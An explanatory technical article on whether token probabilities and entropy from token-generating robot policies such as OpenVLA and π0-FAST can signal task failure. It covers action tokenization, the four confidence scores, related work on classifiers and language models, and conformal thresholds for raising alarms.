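# Token probability and entropy as failure signals for robot policies that generate actions as tokens

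## How a robot policy writes actions as tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", and outputs movements for a robot. Roboticists call any mapping from observations to movements a policy. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network trained on internet images and text to write about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

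Some VLAs generate each movement as a language model generates text, as a short sequence of discrete symbols. These symbols are called action tokens, and a decoder turns them into a motor command. A language model computes a probability for every token it could generate next, so these VLAs produce such probabilities with every movement, without extra computation. Low probabilities might be a sign that the robot is failing. Whether they are depends in part on what a single token represents, which varies considerably between models.

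The field of vision-language-action (VLA) models is young, and researchers define the term differently. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, counted submissions with the keyword "Vision-Language-Action" to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found one for the 2024 meeting, nine for 2025 and 164 for 2026. Reuss uses "VLA" only for models with large-scale pretraining on images and text, while others apply it to any policy that takes pictures and instructions. These models fail often enough to need monitoring. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector of the same name, reported success rates for recent VLAs of 80 to 90% on tasks from their training and 30 to 60% on new ones.

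### One decision of OpenVLA

*CrossVLA* (2026) treats OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, as the canonical open token-generating VLA. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports training the model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations and running it at about six decisions a second on a single high-end graphics card.

Each decision begins with one camera image and the instruction. In the original design, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), two networks called vision encoders each turn the image into 256 vectors (lists of numbers), one for each patch. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 then processes the image and instruction as one sequence and continues it with seven tokens. Three tokens give the change in the position of the robot's hand, three give the change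 in its orientation, and one gives the state of the gripper. The model keeps no history and receives only the current image at each time step, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025).

A language model can output only tokens from a fixed list, so OpenVLA converts the real numbers that describe a movement into tokens by binning. For each of the movement's seven dimensions, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range ran from −2 cm to +2 cm along one axis, each bin would cover about 0.16 mm. An earlier model, RT-2, used the minimum and maximum instead, so a few outlying movements could widen every bin. Llama 2's tokenizer had only 100 spare slots for new tokens, so OpenVLA overwrote the tokenizer's 256 least-used tokens.

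For each of the seven positions the network first computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of candidate k, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each bin's probability lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there were only three bins, with logits of 4, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes the policy as then picking the bin with the highest probability. The robot moves the same way whether that bin had a probability of 0.7 or 0.99, so the probabilities contain information that nobody could recover by watching the arm.

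The model generates the tokens one after another, and each depends on those before it. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the general formula for a sequence of L tokens q, with c standing for the image and instruction:

$$p(q_{1:L} \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)$$

If seven tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the whole movement has a probability of about 0.48. The decoder converts the seven bins back into numbers, the robot carries out the movement, and the cycle starts again with a new image.

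Training used the standard objective for language models. For every recorded movement, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's token. The developers found that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens in the training data correctly, and the final run made 27 passes through the dataset. The objective covers only the next token in a demonstration and doesn't measure whether the robot completes its task, so any link between token probability and task success is a by-product.

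### Compressing a chunk of movements

OpenVLA outputs one small movement at a time. Many other policies output an action chunk, a run of future movements, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy computes the next chunk. Binning works poorly for chunks because it needs one token per dimension per time step. A two-armed robot with 14 dimensions and 50 movements a second would need 700 tokens for each second of movement.

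Those tokens would also nearly repeat one another, since a smooth movement changes little in a fiftieth of a second. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, showed on a toy problem how this repetition harms training. They trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four given points, and raised the number of time steps per curve from 25 to 800. The curves stayed equally simple, but the error of the model with binned outputs rose steeply until the model just copied its first value. When neighbouring tokens are so alike, a model can easily reach a low training loss by copying the previous one. A high probability on such a token may therefore be a poor indication of whether the movement is good.

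Pertsch and colleagues proposed an alternative, frequency-space action sequence tokenization (FAST), which compresses the chunk before it reaches the model. It first rescales each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data fall at −1 and 1. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to describe each dimension's path over the chunk as a sum of cosine waves. Slow waves capture the overall shape of the movement, and fast waves capture sudden jumps. Next, FAST multiplies the strength of each wave by ten and rounds to a whole number, which turns most of the values into zeros. It arranges the resulting integers in a single row, with the slowest waves of all dimensions first. Finally, byte-pair encoding, a compression method used in language models, replaces frequent combinations of integers with single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024.

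Pertsch and colleagues compared the average number of tokens that the two methods need for one second of movement:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Movements per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding (two arms) | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

The FAST figures are averages because the number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk. The same team used FAST to build π0-FAST, a VLA based on a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. π0-FAST matched the performance of π0, a related model that generates no discrete tokens, with a fifth of the training compute. However, it took about 750 milliseconds to generate each chunk, compared with 100 for π0, because it has to generate the chunk's 30 to 60 tokens one at a time.

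π0-FAST differs from OpenVLA in what each token's probability refers to, as well as in the number of tokens. In OpenVLA, a low probability on the seventh token concerns the gripper at the current moment. In π0-FAST, each cosine wave spans the whole chunk, and byte-pair encoding can merge the waves of several dimensions into one token, so a low probability on the third token might concern the broad movement of several joints over the next second. A token's position in the sequence mostly reflects how coarse or fine a feature of the movement it helps to encode.

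Other token-based models encode actions differently. Of the four models Zollo and Zemel studied, MolmoAct uses several tokens for each action dimension, UniVLA generates codes for learned "latent" actions, and NORA generates compressed action chunks. *ActionPiece* (2026) surveys other tokenizers, which use a neural network to learn their codes from movement data instead of using fixed cosine waves.

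### Models without token probabilities

π0 works by flow matching, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe. The model starts with a chunk of 50 movements filled with random noise. A network takes the images, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and the current noisy chunk, and computes a velocity v, the direction in which every number in the chunk should shift. The chunk A then moves a small step that way, A + 0.1·v, and after ten such steps the noise has become a usable movement. At no point does the model choose from a list of candidates, so there is no softmax over bins and no token probability to collect. *CrossVLA* adds that neither flow matching nor diffusion, a closely related method that also refines noise step by step, offers a closed-form log-probability for the chunk as a whole. Black and colleagues do speak of "action tokens", but they mean slots in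 the network that hold continuous numbers. *SAFE* accordingly reports no token-based results for π0.

A simpler method, which also eliminates the token probabilities, is to predict the numbers of a chunk directly. *FocusVLA* (2026) describes a shift from discrete tokens to small output networks that do this. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the developers of OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT, replaced the language model's output layer with a four-layer network that outputs continuous movements.

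It is hard to say what percentage of current VLAs still generate tokens. Reuss reviewed most of the 164 conference submissions but gave no breakdown by output type, and the rest of the evidence is qualitative. In December 2025, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) still called token-by-token or step-by-step generation standard in "early and many recent VLA models". By contrast, *ActionCache* (2026) observes that many recent models use diffusion-based outputs, especially flow matching, and *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) associates action tokens with early VLAs and continuous generators with more recent ones. Still, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents discrete and continuous outputs as two parallel routes, and researchers continue to publish new tokenizers and new methods for steering π0-FAST, including *Steering Autoregressive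 Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026). Token probabilities are therefore available for one of the two main families of VLA, probably the less popular one.

### Rollouts, failures and alarms

Research on failure detection gives each rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task, a single label of success or failure. The training data in *SAFE* don't mark when a rollout went wrong, so a failure label may also cover a long stretch of competent movement before the robot, for example, drops a pot.

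A failure detector receives what the policy has observed and computed so far and outputs a failure score, which should be higher when the robot is failing. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Scores built from token probabilities are among those that require the least computation, because they need no second model and no extra run of the policy.

After an alarm, the robot can stop, backtrack to a safer position, or ask for help so that a person can take over the controls. Zollo and Zemel also suggest refining the instruction. Timing matters because an alarm that comes after a glass has fallen is too late to save it. In one of their simulated examples, a robot was told to put a wine bottle on a rack. The policy's confidence dropped sharply between 20 and 40% of the way through the attempt, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. A rule that halted the robot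 when its confidence was unusually low for that stage and its hand was close to an object could have stopped it before contact. The same rule would have interrupted a successful attempt during the grasp, and Zollo and Zemel offer it only as an illustration.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study how robots learn one task after another, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. Each task has a written instruction and a formal goal, such as a particular object being inside a particular container. The simulator checks whether the goal is met, so no one has to label each rollout as a success or failure by hand.

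Studies of VLAs generally use four suites of ten tasks:

- **Spatial:** the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls, and only their location tells them apart.
- **Object:** the robot has to pick up and place a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** the objects and their layout stay the same, and the instruction asks for something different each time.
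- **10, also called Long:** the tasks take longer and mix objects, layouts and goals.

Zollo and Zemel ran each task from 50 different starting arrangements, which makes 500 rollouts per suite.

A robot that can attempt many tasks needs a failure detector that also works on tasks for which nobody has collected failures. *SAFE* therefore divides tasks into seen tasks, whose rollouts are used to build and tune the detector, and unseen tasks, which are held out. On LIBERO-10, three of the ten tasks, picked at random, were unseen. Of the rollouts from the other seven, 60% were used for training and 40% for tuning and checking. "Unseen" here means unseen by the detector. The policies in these simulated tests had already trained on LIBERO, so an unseen task could be familiar to the robot. A separate experiment on a real arm came closer to testing tasks new to both the detector and the policy, because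 the researchers gave π0-FAST no additional training for the 13 tasks it used.

In *SAFE*'s LIBERO-10 rollouts, OpenVLA succeeded 53.7% of the time, π0-FAST 60.2% and π0 85.2%, which left plenty of failures to detect. By October 2025, however, Reuss considered LIBERO "basically solved", with several newer models averaging 95 to 98% success across its four suites. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time fails only about ten times in 500 rollouts, too few to measure a failure detector's performance with any precision. Older models therefore remain useful for testing detectors, and *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still used OpenVLA.

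## The four confidence scores and how to compute them

OpenVLA produces seven probability distributions for every small movement, and π0-FAST produces 30 to 60 for every chunk, but a failure detector needs a single number for each decision. Each of the four token scores is either the largest or the average of the uncertainties computed at each token.

### The formulas

Suppose the model generates m tokens for one decision, and let p_i be the probability it gave to the token it chose at position i. The negative log-probability (NLL) of that token is −ln p_i. It is 0 when p_i is 1 and rises as p_i falls, to 0.105 at 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5 and 4.605 at 0.01. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the NLLs of OpenVLA's seven tokens sum to the NLL of the whole movement.

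Entropy depends on all the candidates at a position, including those the model did not choose. If p_{i,k} is the probability of candidate k at position i, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k} \ln p_{i,k}$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. For 256 bins, the maximum is ln 256, or about 5.55 nats. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives an example with unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a language model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are plausible, so the distribution may be flat and the entropy high.

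The four scores are then:

$$\text{largest NLL} = \max_i \,(-\ln p_i) \qquad \text{average NLL} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i$$

$$\text{largest entropy} = \max_i H_i \qquad \text{average entropy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H_i$$

In code, this takes a few lines:

```
for each token i = 1 ... m of the decision:
    p      = softmax(logits at position i)
    nll[i] = -ln( p[chosen token] )
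    H[i]   = -sum over k of p[k] * ln( p[k] )

largest_nll     = max(nll)     average_nll     = mean(nll)
largest_entropy = max(H)       average_entropy = mean(H)
```

Average NLL has the same form as the training loss, but it is computed on the tokens the model chose, because a deployed robot has no demonstration to compare with. A low value therefore means only that the model gave those tokens a high probability.

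The scores take very little computation. For OpenVLA, the entropies require a sum over 7 × 256 = 1,792 terms. Methods that compare several sampled movements take more; *SAFE* measured π0-FAST as 2.21 times slower when it generated ten samples instead of one. Computing the scores requires only access to the logits, not labelled successes or failures, although choosing an alarm threshold requires some recorded rollouts. Some commercial language models return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which is enough to compute the NLL of a likely token but only to approximate the entropy.

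### What "max prob." means

Many results for these scores appear under confusing labels. *SAFE* took its formulas from *Look Before You Leap* by Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), a study of language models, and kept the short names used there. "Max prob." looks like the highest probability, but the maximum applies to −ln p, so the score picks out the *least* probable of the chosen tokens. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use clearer names for the same quantities:

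| Score | Label in *SAFE* | Label in Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest NLL | Max prob. | Max NLL |
| Average NLL | Avg prob. | Avg. NLL |
| Largest entropy | Max entropy | Max Entropy |
| Average entropy | Avg entropy | Avg. Entropy |

Elsewhere in robotics, "maximum probability" literally means the highest probability at a token position. *SCALE* (2026) defines the uncertainty at each position as one minus this probability. The "token probability" metric in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) also starts from the highest probability at each position, then aggregates over the tokens. If OpenVLA always chooses the most likely bin, each movement has seven of these highest probabilities, and "max prob." in *SAFE* depends only on the lowest of them.

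### Largest against average

Using the largest value instead of the average can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the model gives each of the seven chosen tokens in action A a probability of 0.75. In action B, it gives six tokens 0.99 and the other 0.20.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLL | 0.288 | 0.239 |
| Largest NLL | 0.288 | 1.609 |
| Perplexity | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.750 | 0.788 |
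| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.750 | 0.877 |

Action A is more suspicious by average NLL, but action B is far more suspicious by largest NLL. Which ranking is more useful depends on what the low-probability token controls. One bad token could ruin the attempt if it closes the gripper around a glass. But if the token sets the wrist angle while the arm crosses empty space, several angles may be equally good. Zollo and Zemel similarly suggest that isolated low-probability tokens may not indicate a genuine risk.

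Largest NLL also tends to rise with the number of tokens. If each token had an independent 5% chance of exceeding some NLL threshold, the largest NLL would exceed it 30% of the time with seven tokens, 79% with 30 tokens, and 95% with 60 tokens. Real tokens aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. For π0-FAST, whose chunks vary in length, a value may be high partly because the movement took many tokens to describe. Averaging NLL over the tokens removes most of this effect.

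The table's other rows express the average NLL in other forms. Perplexity, a standard measure for language models, is e raised to the power of the average NLL. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities, which is the m-th root of their product. Average NLL, perplexity and the geometric mean therefore always rank decisions by confidence in the same order.

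The arithmetic mean, which Zollo and Zemel use as their main measure of confidence, adds the probabilities and divides by m. It is never lower than the geometric mean, and a single improbable token lowers it far less. If the doubtful token in action B fell from 0.20 to 0.01, the arithmetic mean would drop only from 0.88 to 0.85, while the geometric mean would drop from 0.79 to 0.51. Calibration measures which of the two better matches the robot's success rate. For MolmoAct, which uses several tokens per dimension, Zollo and Zemel average within each dimension before averaging across dimensions, so that dimensions with more tokens don't get more weight.

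Each of these scores describes a single decision. A rollout contains many decisions, so researchers also have to choose how to combine the scores over time. For example, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) includes a running average among its baselines.

### NLL against entropy

NLL and entropy can disagree because NLL depends on one candidate's probability and entropy on all of them. Take a position where the chosen bin has a probability of 0.5. In one case, a single other bin has the remaining 0.5. In another, the remaining 0.5 is spread evenly over the other 255 bins. The NLL is 0.693 both times. The entropy is 0.693 when there is one rival and about 3.46 when there are 255:

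$$-0.5 \ln 0.5 \;-\; 255 \cdot \frac{0.5}{255} \ln \frac{0.5}{255} \approx 0.347 + 3.117 = 3.464$$

Entropy distinguishes a model that has narrowed the movement down to two options from one that favours a single option and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 255, which gives no further information about where the hand should go. This distinction might matter if a scattered distribution tends to appear when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

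NLL and entropy don't depend on how far apart the bins are. For the same probabilities, both scores are identical whether the policy is choosing between two neighbouring bins or between bins at opposite ends of the range. The first choice might shift the hand by a fraction of a millimetre, while the second might determine whether the hand passes a bottle on the left or on the right.

Other scores computed from the same probabilities can reverse this order. *SentryVLA* (2026) includes the margin between the two highest probabilities, where a small margin counts as uncertain. The margin is 0 for the two-way tie and about 0.498 for the scattered distribution with 255 rivals, so the tie is more uncertain by this measure. *SentryVLA* also includes DeepGini, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. DeepGini is 0.50 for the tie and 0.75 for the scattered distribution, in agreement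 with entropy.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

A policy can choose each token by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely candidate. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* and Zollo and Zemel both describe policies that do this. Sampling draws a candidate at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely of the 256 bins, so the chosen token has a probability of at least 1/256 and an NLL of at most 5.55. Its NLL also can't exceed the entropy at the same position. In action B, for example, greedy decoding would choose a token with a probability of 0.20 only if no other bin had a higher probability. At least five bins would then have to share the probability, so the entropy would be at least 1.609, which is the token's NLL.

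When the model samples its tokens, the NLL depends partly on chance. Suppose one bin has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The NLL is 0.105 if the model draws the likely bin and 2.303 if it draws the unlikely one, although the robot's situation is the same. Averaged over many draws, the NLL approaches the entropy, which is 0.325 whichever bin the model draws. A high NLL under sampling can still be useful, because it shows that the robot is about to make a movement to which the model assigned a low probability. Entropy also depends somewhat on chance, because each sampled token affects the distributions at later positions.

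### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. With the three logits from the earlier softmax example (4, 3 and 1), the scores change as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of the top bin | Its NLL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.129 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.349 | 0.714 |
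| 2 | 0.547 | 0.604 | 0.953 |

The most likely bin is the same at all three temperatures, so under greedy decoding the robot moves identically. Software often treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding. Scores computed in that limit would be zero, barring exact ties, so the probabilities have to come from the logits before that temperature is applied.

Temperature can also change which of two decisions looks more confident. For example, one position might have a single alternative bin with a logit 0.5 below the top bin's, while a second has 255 alternatives with logits all 6 below the top. At a temperature of 1, the top bins have nearly equal probabilities, 0.62 in the first position and 0.61 in the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.07, and at 0.5 they are 0.73 and 0.998. Two studies that use the same model at different temperatures may therefore get different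 detection results.

### Which tokens the softmax covers

OpenVLA's language model can output words as well as action tokens, so a programmer can apply the softmax to the whole vocabulary or only to the 256 action bins. Let S be the total probability of the action bins under the full softmax. Restricting the softmax to the action bins divides each bin's probability by S, which lowers each action token's NLL by −ln S.

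The effect on entropy can be much larger. Suppose the chosen bin has a probability of 0.6, another bin has 0.2, and 10,000 word tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally. After the restriction, the two bins have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The NLL falls from 0.511 to 0.288, and the entropy from 2.79 to 0.56. The entropy can also rise, for example when the probability outside the bins was concentrated on one word. A well-trained policy probably gives words very little probability, because its training data contain only action tokens at these positions, so whether the softmax is restricted hardly matters. If a policy started to give words more probability, that could be a warning, and a restricted softmax would hide it.

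The number of candidates also sets the maximum entropy. Zollo and Zemel report that UniVLA chooses each latent action token from 16 codes, which caps the entropy at 2.77 nats. A FAST vocabulary of 1,024 tokens allows up to 6.93 nats. When *SCALE* uses entropy as a baseline, it divides the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

That correction doesn't make models fully comparable, because some ways of encoding movements produce more predictable tokens than others. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compared tokenizers on the same robot data and found that one based on a cosine transform reduced token entropy by 0.75 bits (0.52 nats), although it reproduced the original movements less exactly. For policies trained with a vocabulary of 256 action tokens, the average NLL of the demonstrated tokens on one task was 3.419 nats with the cosine-based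 tokenizer and 3.513 with the alternative. A threshold tuned on one model is therefore unlikely to suit another that encodes movements differently.

### Origins in classifiers and translation

The idea of using output probabilities to catch mistakes is older than VLAs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well a classifier's highest softmax probability separates its correct answers from its errors. They measured ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen error; guessing gives 50%. ROC-AUC was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for photographs in ten categories and 87% for photographs in a hundred categories.

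The probabilities were much less reliable as literal estimates of the chance of being correct. The digit classifier assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong answers and 91% to its answers on images of random noise. Its probabilities still ranked noise below real digits most of the time, with a ROC-AUC of 90%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the distribution is from uniform, which is equivalent to entropy for a fixed number of classes. Its results were close to those of the highest probability. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the highest probability as a baseline that was "nontrivial to surpass".

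A classifier gives one answer, whereas a translation system or a robot policy generates a sequence. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended the approach to sequences and divided by length so that long outputs would not look uncertain just for being long. They ranked translations and speech transcripts by uncertainty and scored how well the ranking matched output quality, from 0% (no information) to 100% (a perfect match). For English–German translation, a score equivalent to average NLL reached 45.8% and average entropy reached 28.1%. The gap was smaller for clean recorded speech, at 65.9% against 61.2%.

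Malinin and Gales attribute the gap to the tokens that the system did not generate. Entropy relates to the chance of any error at a position, while NLL relates to the chance that the generated token is the error. Translation usually allows several good wordings, so the probabilities of the unused ones add irrelevant information to the entropy. Robot movements might be similar, since an arm can often reach a cup along several paths. The evidence is indirect, however, because these results come from ensembles that combine the predictions of six or ten models, and a VLA is normally a single model.

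The same study found a case in which the scores were misleading. When given French sentences, the English–German system often copied the input to the output with high confidence. Average NLL distinguished French from English input with a ROC-AUC of only 18.5%, so the system usually appeared more certain about French, which it could not translate, than about English.

### Language models

Manakul, Liusie and Gales defined the four scores in their present form in 2023, to find false statements in text. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style articles about people and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained something inaccurate, so guessing would score 73.0 on their performance measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. They report 83.2 for average NLL. Their results table, which *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) reproduces,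 gives 87.5 for largest NLL and 85.8 for largest entropy. They computed entropy over only the five most likely tokens, which may have lowered its score.

The probabilities had to come from the model that wrote the text. When the researchers used LLaMA, another language model, to compute probabilities for GPT-3's sentences, the largest NLL scored 74.0, barely better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues ran a broader test and found the four scores weaker. A later version of their paper compares twelve uncertainty methods on eight general language models and four tasks, including summarisation and translation. Methods that sample several answers and measure how much they differ had the strongest correlation with answer quality in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and task. The four scores together did so in only one. Performance also varied widely. Average entropy had a correlation of −0.65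 with the quality of news summaries by the model Phi-3, meaning that higher entropy went with worse summaries. For the model Gemma 2 on a set of factual questions, the correlation was +0.30, so higher entropy went with better answers.

The four scores did somewhat better on computer code, where they came first in three of 14 combinations. Huang and colleagues suggest that code offers fewer ways than prose to express the same thing, so uncertainty is more likely to reflect a real problem. In their tables, average NLL did better than largest NLL in 25 of the 32 language combinations, but largest NLL did better in nine of the 14 for code. One plausible reason is that a single wrong token can break a program but usually does little harm to a paragraph. Even for code, the results were erratic, with the ROC-AUC of largest NLL ranging from 91% for GPT-4o mini on one set of problems to 36% for CodeQwen1.5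 on another.

More recent work on language models builds on such scores. Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, computed an entropy-based score from a small set of the most likely candidates at each token, such as the top ten. The score alone gave only baseline performance on question answering, which they improved by training a detector on labelled examples. In the same year, *SAFE* applied the four scores to VLAs, also as baselines, on the grounds that uncertainty about a movement may indicate that the policy lacks the ability to do the task.

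## From scores to an alarm, and how to test it fairly

The four token scores change at every decision, so a monitor needs a rule for using them to decide whether to stop the robot. That rule and the way researchers test a score both affect how well the score appears to work.

### From one decision to a whole rollout

*SAFE* tried two versions of each token score: the value from the current decision alone, and the sum of all values since the rollout began. It kept whichever version better separated failures from successes on seen tasks.

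The current value responds to short spikes, such as brief uncertainty during a grasp. The running sum responds more to uncertainty that persists. If one rollout has an average entropy of 0.6 and another 0.5, their sums after 100 decisions are 60 and 50, and a single spike of 3 would hardly change the comparison. NLL and entropy are never negative, so the running sum never falls.

The monitor raises the alarm the first time the failure score s_t reaches the threshold h. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time accordingly:

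$$t_{\text{det}} = \min\{t : s_t \ge h\}$$

If the score never reaches the threshold, there is no alarm and no detection time. One crossing triggers the alarm, so with a constant threshold, whether it goes off depends only on the rollout's highest score. A single spike can therefore stop a robot that was doing well. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, reduces this risk by replacing each score with a weighted average over a window of 50 samples, giving the most recent samples the most weight.

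### A threshold from 20 successes

A developer can set the threshold without seeing a single failure. Suppose she records 20 successful rollouts, notes the peak score of each, and wants at most 10% of future successes to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for setting such limits, gives a simple rule. With n calibration rollouts and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

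$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 21 \times 0.9 \rceil = 19$$

If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the 20 calibration rollouts, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 19th smallest calibration peak only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability is 2/21, or 9.5%. This holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution. *The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) proves the exact rate and shows where the method stops working. With 20 rollouts, there is no finite threshold for a target false-alarm rate below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

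The 9.5% is an average over all the sets of 20 rollouts that the developer might have recorded. The threshold from her own set could have a higher false-alarm rate, and there is about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds 20%.

The guarantee also covers only successful rollouts. If all rollouts had the same length, a random score would meet the 10% target but catch only about 10% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a guarantee on detection would require failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

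The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm, so a 10% target does not make each alarm 90% likely to be right, although *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. If a policy would succeed in 980 of 1,000 rollouts, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate stops 98 of those successes. Even if it also catches all 20 failures, only 17% of its alarms (20 of 118) are correct.

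### A threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold ignores the fact that some stages of a task are normally more uncertain than others. A policy may be less confident during every grasp, including the successful ones, than while the arm crosses empty space. Functional conformal prediction, which Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed for data in the form of curves, sets a threshold for each time step. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, applied it to robot policies, and *SAFE* follows their version. Park and colleagues give the steps most clearly:

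1. Divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. Park and colleagues put 30% in group A and 70% in group B. They extend short rollouts to a common length by repeating the last score.
2. From group A, compute the average score μ_t at each step and a spread σ_t, which is the largest distance from that average at that step, leaving out the most unusual rollouts.
3. For each rollout j in group B, find its largest excess over the average, measured in units of the spread:

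$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

4. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of the values D_j lie at or below it. The threshold at step t is μ_t + hσ_t.

The last step repeats the ranking from the 20-rollout example, using D_j instead of the peak score. Suppose h is 1.1. If successful rollouts have an average NLL of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2 at step 50, the threshold is 0.62. If the average is 0.9 and the spread is 0.5 at step 150, during a grasp, the threshold is 1.45. An NLL of 1.0 would raise the alarm at step 50 but not at step 150.

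Because D_j is the maximum over the whole rollout, the guarantee is that a new successful rollout has at most a probability α of ever crossing the threshold. As *SAFECAST* (2026) explains, lowering α raises the threshold and reduces false alarms.

Xu and colleagues tried the time-varying threshold on STAC, a detector that sums the disagreement between consecutive action chunks and normally compares the total with a constant. A constant threshold has to exceed the total that a normal success accumulates by its end, so a failure usually crosses it late. On a task in which the robot puts a square nut on a peg, STAC with a constant threshold raised its alarms after 352 steps on average, although successes took only 151. The time-varying threshold cut the average alarm time to 119 steps. It gave earlier alarms in all eight settings but reduced accuracy in three.

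Park and colleagues compared thresholds for their own detector, which reads internal features. For π0 on unseen tasks, balanced accuracy was 70.3% with a constant conformal threshold and 89.2% with a time-varying one. For OpenVLA, the two thresholds gave nearly the same balanced accuracy, 83.3% and 83.4%.

Each method requires enough successful rollouts, which are slow to collect on a real robot. Xu and colleagues had 629 successes in the equivalent of group B for the simulated nut task. For real robots cleaning up a spill, they had 12 to 18, fewer than the minimum of 19 that a 5% target requires.

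### Why the guarantee weakens on new tasks

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new rollout could have been any one of the calibration rollouts. A task outside the calibration set breaks this assumption. If successful attempts at the new task normally have higher scores, many of them will cross a threshold fitted to the old tasks.

*SAFE* fits its thresholds on successful runs from seen tasks and tests them on unseen tasks. With the paper's own detectors, the share of successful runs that raised no alarm was close to the intended 1 − α on two of five benchmarks and below it on the other three. None of the baselines, which include token scores for policies that generate tokens, met this target consistently on all the benchmarks. Park and colleagues also describe exchangeability as only approximate for unseen tasks.

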